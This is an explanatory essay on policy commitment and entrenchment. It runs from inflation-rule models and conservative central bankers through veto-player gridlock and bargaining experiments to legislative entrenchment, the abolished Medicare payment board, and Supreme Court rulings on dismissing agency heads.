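One compromise is an escape clause, which fixes policy in ordinary years and lifts the restriction in emergencies. Suppose that one year in three brings a shock of 6, equally likely to be up or down, and the other years bring none, so σ² is again 12. The law requires zero inflation in the quiet years and lets the government choose inflation in the others. People can't tell which kind of year is coming, so they expect inflation of 0.4, compared with 2 under full discretion. The expected loss is 10.8, compared with 14 under full discretion and 16 under a strict zero-inflation rule.

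The emergency clause works only if outsiders can tell an emergency from an excuse. If the government can declare an emergency whenever it likes, people will expect inflation of 2 again and the loss will return to 14. Kydland and Prescott suggested institutions that would make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". For example, Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. This delay would leave a later Congress free to change its mind, and would mainly prevent surprises that hurt people who have already signed contracts.

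Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different compromise in 1985. The government appoints a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than society does, and lets that person set policy freely. Suppose the banker gives inflation three times the weight that society gives it. People then expect inflation of only about 0.7, and the banker still offsets a quarter of each shock. The expected loss is 5.7 in the calm economy and 11.9 in the turbulent one, in both cases lower than under the fixed rule or discretion.

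| Arrangement (*k* = 2) | Expected loss, σ² = 2 | Expected loss, σ² = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 9 | 14 |
| Zero inflation every year | 6 | 16 |
| Banker who gives inflation triple weight | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| Zero inflation except in emergencies | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Rule that covers every shock | 5 | 10 |

(For σ² = 2, the emergencies in the fourth row are as frequent as before but smaller.)

A still more conservative banker is not always better. In the turbulent economy, one who gave inflation about ten times society's weight would do no better than discretion, and one who cared only about inflation would reproduce the fixed rule. The best weight is about 4.6 in the calm economy and 2.1 in the turbulent one, so a government that expects large shocks should appoint someone closer to its own views.

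Delegation helps only if the government cannot overrule the banker. Otherwise, it will do so whenever surprise inflation looks attractive, and people will expect that. But independence is also risky, as Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) explained in *Institutional commitments and democracy*. The banker is useful because he wants something different from the government, and the more freedom he has, the more easily he can act against its interests. Independent central banks are the standard example of this kind of delegation, and economists have studied their inflation records at length.

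These comparisons assume that a government decides only once whether to bind itself. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, pointed out that a government that does not bind itself today can still do so tomorrow. Suppose it does not know whether it faces the calm economy or the turbulent one, thinks both equally likely, and will find out after one term. The fixed rule has an average loss of 11 per term and discretion 11.5, so binding appears slightly better. Over two terms, an irrevocable rule has an average loss of 22. If the government waits instead, it loses 11.5 in the first term. It then adopts the rule if the economy is calm, for a loss of 6, or keeps discretion if it is turbulent, for a loss of 14. The average loss is therefore 10 in the second term and 21.5 over both, so waiting is better.

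Haubrich and Ritter found that the option to wait favours whichever regime is already in place, rules or discretion, and that more uncertainty strengthens this effect. In the example, a rule that bound the government for one term and then came up for review would do even better, with a total of 21, provided people trusted it for the whole term.

### What makes a promise believable

In these models, an announcement changes nothing because people base their expectations on what the government will want to do later. In a 1991 essay that North summarises, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two kinds of credible commitment. A commitment is credible in the motivational sense if the person who made it will still want to honour it when the time comes, as when a king repays his debts because he hopes to borrow again. It is credible in the imperative sense if that person has to honour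 it, either because somebody will force them to, as when a parliament or a court can compel the king to pay, or because they no longer have the choice.

Barro and Gordon worked out how far reputation alone can support a promise. In their model, people trust the government's announced inflation rate as long as it kept its word the year before. If it cheats, they expect the high inflation that comes with discretion for one year and then trust it again. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains exactly as much this year as it loses next year from the lack of trust. But it cares a little less about next year, so nobody believes the promise because the government would break it.

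A promise of low but positive inflation can be believable because the gain from breaking it is smaller than for a promise of zero inflation, while the penalty is nearly as large. If inflation under discretion would be 10 per cent and the government gives next year's losses 0.9 times the weight of this year's, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is about 0.5 per cent. With a weight of 0.5, the lowest rate is 3.3 per cent. Reputation therefore constrains a government least when it is most preoccupied with the present, as in a war.

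The result also depends on how long people withhold their trust, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to determine this. If trust returned at once, reputation would not restrain the government. Their mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the final year the government has no future trust to lose, so people expect it to cheat. It then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

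Sánchez-Cuenca rejects the idea of a motivational commitment. He argues that people who will want to carry out a plan anyway don't need to bind themselves to it. He uses "commitment" only when somebody removes an option or attaches a penalty to it, which can include staking their reputation. The disagreement is mostly about terms, but the distinction matters for how long a policy lasts. If a government keeps a promise only because it is in its interest, no barrier prevents a successor with other interests from dropping it.

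Legal barriers to change are hard to obtain for much the same reason that they are hard to remove. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which Sánchez-Cuenca discusses, was supposed to balance the American federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. But it was an ordinary law, so Congress could change it by passing another. Congress exempted important programmes from the start, revised the schedule in 1987 and abandoned the law in 1990. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. The law would have been more credible if repealing it had required the consent of many more people, but Congress might never have enacted it if passing it had required the same consent.

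A government can avoid this difficulty if the barrier to repeal is higher than the barrier to adoption. Sánchez-Cuenca's main example is a constitution that a simple majority can approve but only a larger one can amend. A crisis can have the same effect even when adoption and repeal both require a two-thirds majority, if it brings together a majority that nobody can reassemble in normal times. Even then, the barrier is never absolute. Shepsle later stressed, in Muthoo and Shepsle's *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (2017), that people break, reinterpret and revise rules.

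### Binding oneself or binding others

Writers on commitment often compare adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster did much to popularise the comparison but later doubted it. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credited the historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that political actors tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He added that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

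One of the oldest examples supports his doubt. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who compared self-binding by individuals to the laws of the Persians, which even their kings could not repeal. Spinoza cited the Book of Daniel, but in that story King Darius gains nothing from being bound. His officials persuade him to sign a decree aimed at Daniel, and when he wants to save Daniel from the lions, they remind him that he cannot change the decree.

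One way to tell whether a rule binds its makers or only other people is to ask whether its makers would ever have wanted to break it. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a religious government that writes a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution. The government doesn't want shops to open on Sundays anyway, so the ban restricts only shopkeepers and later governments. Another government adds a constitutional ban on subsidies to state-owned firms. It will be tempted to rescue those firms when they are in trouble, so the ban stops it from doing something it would otherwise do.

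Real laws can fit both descriptions. De Figueiredo treats the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 as a way for Democrats to protect low tariffs from later Republican majorities. Sánchez-Cuenca treats it as a way for Congress to restrain its own members, who each wanted protection for local industries even though most would have preferred lower tariffs overall. Democrats passed the law over Republican opposition, by 274 to 111 in the House, which fits de Figueiredo's account. But the president's new authority to cut tariffs lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, and he could cut them by no more than half. These limits made the law a weak protection against a Republican majority, and they make more sense if Congress wanted to restrain itself while keeping ultimate control.

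Self-binding can also come too late. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the Sirens, but the political scientist Adam Przeworski objected that governments usually bind themselves after the pressure has begun. Suppose miners strike against the closure of their pits, and the government promises them subsidies to end the strike. The miners will want a guarantee, so the government may use the devices described above to make a wasteful policy permanent. Elster replied that many broken promises have nothing to do with such pressure, because even a politician devoted to the general welfare can face time inconsistency. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that rulers can learn from past temptations, for example by limiting their wartime powers in peacetime.

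Ulysses told his crew before the Sirens' song to keep him tied up, then signalled to them during it to untie him. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how they knew which order to trust. They had a fairly good reason to trust the first, because he had warned them that the song would affect his judgement. A constitution's founders seldom have such a reason to distrust a majority fifty years later, which may want something different because it knows more or because it consists of different people.

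Stephen Holmes, a political theorist whom Sánchez-Cuenca quotes, defended constitutional limits by arguing that a people needs settled procedures before it can decide anything: "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands." Sánchez-Cuenca agrees that democracy needs some such rules, but points out that this does not justify making any particular set hard to change. He accepts barriers to changing the basic procedures, because otherwise politicians would spend their time fighting over the rules. He finds barriers much harder to justify when they protect a particular policy, and he includes independent central banks in this criticism.

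The inflation model gives a reason to protect a particular policy, but in it everyone shares the same aims. The same people gain *k*² from being believed and lose σ²/2 because the rule is rigid, so it makes sense to subtract the loss from the gain. If the founders gain from being believed now and their successors bear most of the later shocks, the founders may choose a rule that does more harm than good overall.

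## Why a new majority often cannot repeal an old decision

Founders who leave their successors a harmful rule must also leave them the power to legislate. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used this point to criticize both main theories of insulation, writing that if a new majority can legislate, "all attempts at insulating are useless." The election that Moe's groups fear may also give their rivals the votes to remove the fixed terms and detailed procedures from the statute. The theory of McCubbins and his colleagues has a similar problem, since a new Congress and president can rewrite the procedures that made the old bargain believable.

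Moe's answer, that American laws are hard to repeal, works only if the winners of an election usually lack the votes to repeal them. Models of voting show when this is the case.

### Counting the votes for repeal

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Suppose policies lie on a line from 1 to 100, and one veto player wants 30 and another wants 70. Neither can move a policy of 50, because any change takes it further from what one of them wants. The same is true of every policy between 30 and 70. A third veto player who wanted 50 would make no difference, but one who wanted 80 would extend the protected range to 80. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart their preferences are. A British government with a disciplined majority is close to being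 a single veto player.

In a legislature that votes by supermajority, some individual members can effectively block change. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) argues that the decisive vote on an American bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a presidential veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no proposal can replace under a given rule.

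Suppose a legislature has 100 members, one at each whole number from 1 to 100 on a policy scale. Each votes for a proposal if it is closer to their own position than the existing policy is. If the existing policy is at 55, a proposal slightly below it wins the votes of members 1 to 54, and no other proposal wins more. Those 54 votes are enough to replace the policy under simple majority rule, which requires 51, but not under a rule that requires 60, even though all 54 members want to move the policy in the same direction.

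Repeating this count for every possible policy gives the gridlock interval under each rule.

| Rule | Existing policies that survive |
|---|---|
| Simple majority (51 votes) | 50 to 51 |
| 60 votes | 41 to 60 |
| Two-thirds (67 votes) | 34 to 67 |
| 60 votes, plus a president at 10 whose veto takes 67 votes to override | 34 to 60 |

In the last row, the president widens the interval on only one side. He opposes moves to the right, so these need 67 votes, but he will sign bills that move policy to the left.

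Answering Lewis requires adding an election to the example. Suppose the legislature adopted a policy of 50, and voters then replace enough members to shift every position nine places to the right. The centre of the chamber is now between 59 and 60, and 59 members want to move the policy to the right. They would do so at once under simple majority rule, but they are one vote short under the 60-vote rule.

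After a shift of ten places, the new majority has the 60 votes but can still change little. The sixtieth supporter is now at 51 and will reject any proposal of 52 or more, because the old policy, at 50, is at least as close. A majority that wants a policy of about 60 therefore has to settle for just under 52. Only after a swing of about 20 places can the members at the centre of the chamber get exactly the policy they want. A newly elected government may therefore be able to replace a few old policies that are far enough from the new centre, but only adjust many others.

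Unified control of government does not remove the interval, since a party with the presidency and 55 Senate seats still needs five votes from the other side. But replacing one veto player is sometimes enough to change a policy. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Krehbiel's book use family leave as an example of gridlock caused by the threat of a veto. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Bill Clinton signed one about two weeks after taking office in 1993. So Lewis's objection is correct for policies that only one person was protecting.

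The model also treats the voting rule as fixed. In 2013 and 2017, simple majorities in the Senate ended the 60-vote requirement for nominations. Senators have kept it for most legislation, perhaps because they expect to need it when they are in the minority. LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* disputes that a minority can stop a determined majority at all. It argues that bills fail when senators are unwilling to make the effort to win. If that is right, the gridlock interval measures how difficult a repeal would be, and a majority that cared enough could still repeal a policy inside it. Whether courts would enforce a barrier against such a majority is a separate legal question.

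### An agency that Congress does not mind

Lewis accepts that supermajority requirements often prevent a new party in power from changing the law. He thinks they explain only half of why insulated agencies last, partly because his earlier research had found that agencies close more often after a different party takes power. His own explanation is that Congress has less reason to abolish an agency that the president does not control.

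Abolishing an agency takes time and political effort, so Congress tolerates agencies whose policies differ somewhat from its own. Suppose, on the same line, that the centre of Congress is at 50 and Congress finds abolition worthwhile only if an agency's policy is more than 25 places away. A president at 85 directs an ordinary agency to adopt his own policy, which is 35 places away, so Congress abolishes the agency. An insulated agency still follows the policy of the Congress that created it, whose centre was at 40. That policy is only ten places away, so Congress leaves the agency alone.

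The argument depends on Congress changing its views more slowly than the presidency does. Lewis supports this with ratings of how liberal or conservative politicians were between 1947 and 1996. In these ratings, the middle member of each chamber moved gradually while presidents swung back and forth. Politicians also cite this kind of stability as a reason to insulate agencies. In the late 1930s, Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because "Transportation should be no political football."

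A president could avoid the problem by directing his agencies to stay within the range Congress accepts. Lewis replies that presidents do take account of Congress but sometimes misjudge it or gamble that it is not paying attention.

Insulated agencies might also last because they are harder to abolish. An agency that Congress creates by statute is harder for a president to close than one created by executive order. Lewis therefore looks separately at fixed terms and at limits on how many commissioners may come from one party. These rules make an agency harder for a president to control but barely affect how hard it is to close, so if they lengthen its life, its policies are probably part of the reason. The test is indirect, because Lewis had no measure of what agencies did and had to assume that insulated ones kept their policies closer to what Congress wanted. If he is right, an insulated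 agency's long life is weaker evidence of obstruction than it looks, because a majority free to close the agency might have kept it anyway.

### Voting against a change because it will be hard to undo

The gridlock interval assumes that legislators vote for whichever policy they prefer today. But most laws stay in force until somebody changes them, so today's decision is also the default in later negotiations. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, studied how this affects votes, using public spending as their main example. In a recession, conservatives and liberals may both want the government to spend more, but conservatives may refuse because they expect liberals to block a return to lower spending once the recession ends.

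Suppose that eight years in ten are normal, one is a recession and one is a boom, in random order. Both parties want high spending in a recession and low spending in a boom. In normal years, liberals want high spending and conservatives want low spending. Any change needs both parties' consent. Spending is low when a recession arrives. Conservatives would gain 3 from higher spending this year, but they would lose 2 in each normal year that it stayed high. On average, four normal years will pass before the next recession or boom, when the parties will agree again. Conservatives therefore expect to lose 8 and gain 3 (ignoring any discount for the future), so they vote against the increase even though both parties want higher spending this year.

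Liberals with matching gains and losses will refuse to cut spending in a boom. Once each party expects the other to refuse, the default will outlast the next boom or recession too, so each has even more reason to defend the default it prefers. In a numerical example from Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 working paper, two players want different policies about a third of the time but vote for different ones about three-quarters of the time. Both prefer the same policy on average, but one likes it less than the other does. She defends the alternative because she wants it whenever they disagree. In the published article, even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

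Under simple majority rule, the problem disappears in this model. The same middle legislator decides every vote and can reverse a change next year, so she loses nothing by agreeing to it now. The problem also disappears if the extra spending lapses after a year, since conservatives then gain 3 and give up nothing. The working paper recommends expiry dates for this reason. It also shows that a default chosen correctly for each state of the economy is always at least as good for total welfare as an inherited one. A single fixed default can be worse than an inherited one if conditions last a long time, because an inherited default lets legislators keep a suitable policy once they have agreed on it.

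A rule intended to favour one policy can also provoke resistance to it. According to the working paper, congressional budget procedure requires 60 per cent of the votes for a measure that increases the deficit, but only a majority for one that reduces it. A senator who might accept a temporary spending cut knows that restoring the money later will take 60 per cent, so she has a stronger reason to oppose the cut. The rule could therefore make deficits harder to reduce.

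In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), Dziuda and Loeper extended the argument to models like Krehbiel's and concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much checks and balances slow change. In the 100-member legislature, some policies outside the interval from 41 to 60 could therefore also survive, because members who want to replace them fear being unable to go back. This effect grows with the size of the majority required and the volatility of the policy environment. In the inflation model, unforeseen change also made a fixed rule more harmful, so legislators may be most reluctant to revise a policy when revision is most useful.

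### Fear of what a first reform will lead to

A reform can also change who makes the next decision. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). Suppose an absolute monarchy is worth 5 a year to the ruling elite, a constitutional monarchy is worth 8, and a democracy is worth 3. The elite would gain from a constitution in the first year, but the constitution would give power to the middle class, which prefers democracy and would introduce it the following year. Over five years, the elite would receive 8 + (4 × 3) = 20 from reform and 25 from keeping the absolute monarchy. The elite therefore rejects reform, even if everyone prefers a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one.

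Here the old arrangement survives because the better one would not last. The elite would agree to a constitutional monarchy if it could be sure that reform would stop there. A barrier to further change can therefore make the first change possible, though it also blocks the democracy that the middle class wants. In the spending example, by contrast, a legislator is more willing to agree to a change that will be easy to reverse. Anyone hoping to encourage reform by adding or removing a barrier would first need to know whether opponents fear being stuck with the reform or fear what will follow it.

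The argument depends heavily on what the elite expects. A ruler who wrongly believes that every concession leads to revolution will refuse harmless reforms and, like the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, never discover his mistake.

### Committees in the laboratory

Economists have tested some of these ideas by paying students to divide money repeatedly in committees, with each division staying in force until the committee agrees on another. *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2006) reports such an experiment with 57 Princeton students in committees of three. A randomly chosen member proposed a division of 60 units, and the committee chose between it and the existing one by majority vote. A die roll determined whether the game continued, which gave the students a reason to think about later rounds.

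All the committees used majority rule. Battaglini and Palfrey varied the available divisions for 21 of the students. In one game, the committee could give each member 20, or give one member 30 and the others 15. Two members always get more from the equal split, so it can beat any alternative. In the other game, the committee could give each member 20, or give two members 30 and the third nothing, so the equal split always loses if members vote for more money. Committees chose the equal split 63 per cent of the time in the first game and 8 per cent in the second. The difference was large and in the direction that theory predicted.

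The theory was less accurate about how long the equal split would last in the second game. It predicted that a committee inheriting the split would abandon it immediately, but committees kept it in 19 of 37 cases. Voting explains little of this, since across both games members voted for the division that immediately paid them more 96 per cent of the time. Battaglini and Palfrey attribute it mainly to members who sometimes proposed keeping the equal split when they could have offered one other person a profitable deal. The other 36 students could divide the money in almost any way. The standard model predicted that one member would take nearly everything each round, but this rarely happened, and many committees shared the money evenly. Battaglini and Palfrey attribute this to students' dislike of large swings in income and find little sign of a concern for fairness.

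Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, had 96 students at the University of California San Diego divide 60 units in committees of three. One member of each committee had a veto, so a new division needed the votes of that member and at least one other. The voting rule stayed the same throughout, but the chance of another round was one half in "impatient" committees and three-quarters in "patient" ones.

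| Existing division | Predicted to survive a round | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split that beats every alternative (Battaglini and Palfrey) | Always | 94% |
| Equal split that loses to every alternative (Battaglini and Palfrey) | Never | 51% |
| Veto player has at least two-thirds (Nunnari) | Almost always | 97% impatient, 98% patient |
| Everyone has at least a quarter (Nunnari) | Never | 55% impatient, 80% patient |

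When a member without a veto held two-thirds or more, that division survived only 22 to 45 per cent of the time. Because members received the veto at random, this is good evidence that a veto protects whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. Veto players also used each round to gain a little more, so their average share rose as the game went on.

The veto players' partners seem to have understood that a concession would weaken them later. When a veto player's proposal passed in patient committees, the partner gained about 9 units on average, compared with about 6 in impatient ones, while the veto player gained less. The partner demands compensation for a worse default, which resembles the conservatives' caution in the spending example.

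Nunnari's theory did not predict that near-equal divisions would survive so often, or that they would last longer in patient committees. A later model in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) may explain why. In that model, two members without a veto can protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares. Each refuses to help the veto player take the other's money, knowing that their own would be next. The experiment came before this model and did not test it directly, but the difference between patient and impatient committees fits it.

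Neither experiment compares a simple majority with a larger one when the last decision becomes the default. An experiment on public debt by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey found that requiring a larger majority led committees to invest more in public goods and borrow less. But the default was the same in every round, so a committee could not entrench its decision by making it the new starting point. The result still suggests that a higher threshold can do more than obstruct change. A larger majority has to satisfy more people, so a narrow coalition has less room to spend shared money on itself.

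Experiments with student committees can test whether people respond to incentives as a model predicts, because the experimenter knows exactly what each person gains and can assign vetoes at random. They cannot show how often real laws outlast the majorities behind them. A legislature also has parties, leaders and long relationships, which can change the result even in a laboratory. Agranov and Tergiman found that standard models predicted some features of bargaining when chance decided who made proposals, but failed when the power to propose depended on what the group had done before.

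The members of these committees also made the decisions they lived with, and their preferences stayed the same throughout a game. The spending example depends on preferences that change, and Lewis's objection concerns newcomers who inherit other people's rules. To test either, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs or replace the members partway through, then compare how often groups under different voting rules abandon earlier decisions.

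## What the law lets one government impose on the next

A requirement for extra votes protects an old policy only if a new majority has to obey it. Suppose 51 members of a 100-seat legislature pass a tax law and add a clause requiring 60 votes to repeal it. After the next election, 59 members want to repeal it. Under the traditional doctrine in Britain and the United States, they can, because a legislature cannot use an ordinary law to bind its successor.

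In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), William Blackstone gave the classic reason why one Parliament cannot bind the next. Parliament is sovereign, so it has no superior, but an earlier Parliament that could limit a later one would be its superior. He applied this to a statute of 1495, which promised people who served the reigning king that no later act of Parliament would condemn them for treason. He thought that the promise held in the ordinary courts but that a later Parliament was free to ignore it.

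A. V. Dicey wrote in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) that Parliaments had tried more than once to bind their successors and had always failed. The legislation that united England and Scotland in 1707 required professors at Scottish universities to accept the Church of Scotland's confession of faith, and the requirement was meant to last for ever. Parliament dropped it for most professors in 1853.

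A later Parliament similarly bypassed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011. The Act required two-thirds of all MPs, or 434, to agree to an early election. On 28 October 2019 the government proposed one and got only 299 votes. The next day it introduced a short bill that set the date directly and needed only a simple majority. The bill got 438 votes, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold anyway, because the main opposition party had changed its mind overnight.

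### Should a legislature be able to entrench a statute?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that the United States should abandon the traditional rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Blackstone's reason for the rule does not apply to Congress, which is not sovereign, and they found nothing in the Constitution that forbids an entrenching statute. They also pointed out that legislatures routinely bind their successors in other ways. Borrowing money or starting a war may restrict later governments far more than a clause requiring 60 votes would.

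Such a clause could also make a government's promises more credible. For example, a smaller tax credit could persuade firms to build power stations if they knew the next government could not easily repeal it.

John Roberts (the law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that the Constitution names the few decisions that need more than a majority, such as ratifying treaties and overriding vetoes, which implies that a majority is enough for the rest. They argued that an entrenching statute would work like a constitutional amendment without being ratified, and would prevent voters from changing a law by electing people who oppose it.

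Debt and war restrict later governments but leave them free to choose how to respond. A Congress that inherits a large debt can raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more. In the tax example, the 59 members can't do the one thing they were elected to do, and the 51 who stopped them never had 60 votes themselves. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who also wrote about the question in 2003, saw this imbalance as the main fault of entrenchment by simple majority. They thought a high threshold for repeal was much easier to defend when the original decision had to meet it too. Using the same threshold removes the imbalance, but it does not help later generations of voters, who had no part in the original decision.

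American courts have kept to the traditional rule.

### How legislatures bind their successors lawfully

The rule that one legislature cannot bind the next covers only ordinary statutes, so a government that wants to bind its successor can look to another authority, most obviously a constitution. Blackstone's argument depends on the two legislatures being equals, and a legislature is not the equal of the constitution that created it. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy. Hungary's requires a two-thirds majority for laws on specified subjects.

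A government can also bind its successors through contracts. In 1795 the Georgia legislature sold about 35 million acres of land to companies that had bribed many of its members. Voters replaced the legislators, and the new legislature cancelled the sale the following year. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court agreed that a legislature can repeal the general laws of an earlier one. But it held that Georgia could not take back land that innocent buyers had since paid for, partly because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

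Courts have limited this exception. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court let Mississippi ban a lottery it had chartered for 25 years, because a state cannot sell its power to protect public morals. In 1996, the Court considered a law that broke earlier promises to savings banks about how they could keep their accounts. It ruled that the new rules stood but the government owed damages. Under a contract of this kind, a later government can change policy if it pays compensation, which can be large. In 2008, Chicago leased its parking meters to a private company for 75 years. If a later council replaces parking spaces with a bus lane, the city has to compensate the company for the lost income.

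A chamber's own rules give weaker protection against change. The Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own procedure, and the Senate's rules, including the 60-vote rule, carry over from one Congress to the next. But a majority of senators can reinterpret those rules at any time if they are willing to accept the consequences.

Ballot measures can be much harder for a legislature to change. In California, the legislature cannot amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless that law permits it or voters approve the change. Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020 with the backing of Uber and other companies, treats their drivers as contractors instead of employees. It lets the legislature make amendments consistent with the measure's purpose, but only by a seven-eighths vote in each chamber, so six of the 40 state senators can block one. The legislature can instead put a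 change to the voters, but the companies can campaign against it.

People who expect to lose at the ballot box may accept a law they dislike to avoid one that would be harder to change. In 2018, after a campaigner gathered enough signatures for a privacy initiative in California, the legislature quickly passed its own privacy law and he withdrew the initiative. Technology companies had opposed both, but the legislature could revise its own law by an ordinary vote.

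### The board that Congress was not supposed to abolish

President Obama's 2010 health law, the Affordable Care Act, created an Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. If officials projected that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the Board's fifteen members would propose savings. The proposals would take effect automatically unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much.

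The law also set out a procedure for ending this arrangement. A member of Congress had to introduce a joint resolution by 1 February 2017, three-fifths of all the members of each house had to vote for it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017. Some critics concluded that if Congress missed these deadlines, it could never abolish the Board. Members introduced resolutions in time, but Congress did not pass one.

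In February 2018, six months after the deadline, Congress abolished the Board anyway in a section of a large budget bill. The Senate passed the bill by 71 to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The House vote was 21 short of the 261 needed to meet the three-fifths threshold in the 2010 law.

The clause had no effect because it governed only one kind of resolution. It offered supporters of that resolution a fast procedure, with committee deadlines and limited debate, in return for meeting the high threshold. Congress could still pass an ordinary bill. Another clause in the 2010 law barred either house from considering a bill to change the special procedure for the Board's proposals. But that was a rule about debate, and each house controls its own rules. The House routinely waives such objections by simple majority.

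Even a plain ban on repeal would have failed under the traditional doctrine, because the Congress of 2018 had the same legislative power as the Congress of 2010. A court would probably not have examined the vote either, since the Supreme Court held in 1892 that judges should accept a bill as properly passed once the leaders of both houses have signed it. No court ever ruled on the clause. One legal challenge to the Board ended in 2014, when an appeals court found the challenge premature.

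The 240 votes understate the opposition to the Board, because members were voting on a whole budget. Three months earlier, the House had voted 307 to 111, well over three-fifths, for a bill that would only have abolished the Board, so the threshold would not have saved the Board even if it had been binding. The House had also voted for abolition in 2012 and 2015, when President Obama opposed it. The president's ordinary veto, which applies to every bill, had protected the Board until 2017, and the special clause had added no protection.

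### Limits on dismissing the heads of agencies

Congress cannot stop a future Congress from abolishing an agency, but for most of the twentieth century it could stop presidents from dismissing an agency's leaders. The main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

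William Humphrey, a Republican, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Roosevelt had good reason to expect the courts to support him, because in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court had held that presidents could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had described their power over executive officers in sweeping terms. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC assisted Congress and the courts and did not exercise the president's executive power. Humphrey had died by then, so the ruling won his heirs only his back pay.

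The decision changed how Congress designed agencies. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that Congress then set up one independent agency after another and gave them more power to make rules and judge disputes. Congress could now give broad powers to commissioners whom the president could not dismiss over policy, whereas before 1935 it had risked giving those powers to the president himself. Gorsuch thinks it quite possible that Congress would not have delegated so much without that assurance.

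The Court applied *Humphrey's Executor* in 1958 to a commission that judged war claims, but later narrowed the ruling in stages. In 1988 it remarked that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935. It then struck down limits on dismissing the heads of two other agencies, in *Seila Law* (2020) and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), without overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the online encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. Both agencies had a single director, so limits on dismissing the members of commissions still seemed fairly safe.

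In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults the statute lists as grounds for dismissal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what was left of that precedent. It found that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies under about 80 statutes, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who run it.

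Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old precedent when it designed its agencies. Chief Justice Roberts answered that this was "precisely the problem", because Congress had used the precedent to take power that belonged to the president. He compared this to the legislative veto, with which Congress gave itself the power to cancel officials' decisions. Congress enacted nearly 300 such vetoes over 50 years before the Court struck them down in 1983. On this reasoning, a protection gains no legal strength from its age or from the number of laws that depend on it.

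The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, in which she objected that the Constitution mentions no way to dismiss officials except impeachment, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. No new majority in Congress had to repeal the protection against dismissal, because the Court changed its mind. The gridlock interval measures only how well a statute is protected against legislators, so it does not account for this risk.

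### An exception for the Federal Reserve

The *Slaughter* ruling left open whether presidents can dismiss governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, at will, but the Court answered that question the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor, in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court voted five to four to keep her in office while she challenged her removal. It held that the limit on dismissing governors is constitutional and that Trump should have given her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

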